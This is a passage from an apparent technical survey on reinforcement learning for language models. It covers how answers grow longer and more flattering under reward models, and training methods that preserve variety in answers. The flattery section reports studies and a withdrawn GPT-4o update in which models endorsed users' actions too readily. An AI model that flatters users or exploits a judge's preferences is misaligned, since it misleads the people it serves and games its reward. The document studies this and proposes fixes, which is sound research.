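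A judge that scored each answer separately and added 0.05 for length would have the same effect. The exaggeration comes from the judge's preference and the weak penalty, so it can occur without a baseline. The form of comparison matters more for when the exaggeration stops. Comparison with a fixed opponent stops rewarding extra length once the model always wins, but ranking answers within a group continues to reward it (see the section on win rates).

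#### Length and formatting

By 2024, evaluators had measured how much length affects which answer wins. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues compared a model with itself after asking it for shorter or longer answers. Its win rate ranged from 23% to 64%. After they adjusted statistically for length, the range narrowed to 42–52%. The same year, the operators of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, found that length influenced votes more than lists, headings or bold type did.

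More recent training runs show that answers can also grow longer when no judge scores them. In *ARMOR*, training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Answer length and training reward kept rising even after scores on new problems had started to fall. Some of the extra length may have been useful reasoning, so this is weaker evidence of exaggeration than a reader's complaint would be.

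GX-Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether a model exaggerates the traits its reward model scores highly. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on chat prompts using one reward model, then used a different one to score its answers to creative questions.

| Training method | Training reward | Score from the other reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 14.8 | 1.32 |
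| RLOO | 15.6 | 1.28 |
| Variety-preserving reward | 15.3 | 1.60 |

RLOO got a higher training reward than GRPO but did no better on the second score. The differences between the two are well within the margins of error, which are about 0.1. The method in the last row, described below, scored higher, which suggests that a varied model may also depend less on one judge's preferences.

#### Flattery

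Flattery is harder to correct because people often like it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair it, yet rated the model's answers as better. A reward based on such ratings favours flattery even when the judge is the person the answer is meant to help.

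In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users rate one answer at a time this way, so here too the model became more flattering without a direct comparison between answers.

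### Training that preserves variety

#### Raising the reward for rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues correct the reward so that the ideal policy gives all good answers equally often. Every answer above a quality threshold gets the reward of a common good answer, plus β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is than that common answer under the reference policy. In the example with four answers, D is a quarter as common as A, so at β = 0.01 a bonus of 0.014 makes the two equally likely.

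With this change, many runs on the task of printing 1 or 2 used both numbers about equally. On the creative questions, the better of two versions averaged 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 4.0 for both GRPO and the starting model. A different measure, based on similarity of meaning, remained below the starting model's level (0.19 against 0.22). In drug molecule design, the method found between 4% and 12% more high-scoring molecules on average over five runs, depending on the task and the score required.

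Sinha and colleagues divide the reward for each answer by that answer's share of the sampled group. If six of eight answers are A and two are B, and all are correct, ordinary GRPO makes no update. After the division, each A earns 1.33 and each B earns 4, against a group average of 2, so the update makes B more common and A less common. In a simulated grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one, while their method found all four and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In a larger grid, the distance fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

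The division makes answers appear in proportion to their rewards. This suits right-or-wrong tasks, but if a judge scored two answers 0.9 and 0.6, the model would give the worse one 40% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues' quality threshold avoids this, although the developer has to choose its value.

#### Replaying past solutions

Neither correction works on a solution that has stopped appearing in the samples. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each distinct correct solution the model finds, up to 16 per problem, and keep training the model on all of them equally. Adding this replay to Dr. GRPO raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 34 percentage points for the half-billion-parameter model and 28 points for the three-billion-parameter model. Variety rose by 0.29 and 0.13, respectively.

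The model gave 0.32 fewer extra correct solutions per problem in eight attempts when the researchers replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model found them, instead of replaying them all equally. There was no clear difference in success. Replay beat eight other training methods on average, although one that rewards rare solutions within each group produced more variety on the ingredients task. The researchers didn't tune the other methods for this benchmark.

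Replay needs a program that can check whether two correct solutions differ. Standard mathematics tests check only the final answer, so each problem has one stored solution. Replay still helped on one set of competition problems, where Dr. GRPO lowered the chance of solving a problem within 32 attempts from 88% to 77% and replay raised it to 85%. But another algorithm, MaxRL, which gives more weight to rare successes, also reached 85% without replay. For essays or advice, a developer would need a judge to decide which answers count as different, and the judge's mistakes would affect what the model practises.

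#### Using the reference policy's correct answers

*ARMOR* adds one correct answer from the reference policy to every group of samples. This keeps the model exposed to solutions it might otherwise drop, without penalising it for finding better ones. It also adjusts the update to account for the mixture of old and new answers. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 45.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.6% to 54.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The chance of success within 16 attempts rose by less than two points for each. Most of the gain therefore came from solving problems more reliably, and the study didn't count distinct solutions.

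Before training, Huang, Xu and Li use another model to generate several methods for each problem. They then sample answers using each method and add a penalty that stops any one method from dominating. They report gains over other training approaches of up to 13.4 percentage points for Qwen models and 11.5 for Phi models. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead approximates the reversed KL within each group of samples, so that the model loses reward for neglecting good answers.

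A developer who can't retrain a model can still mix answers from different models or sample with more randomness. In the ModeBench tests, extra randomness revealed more solutions but sometimes reduced accuracy.
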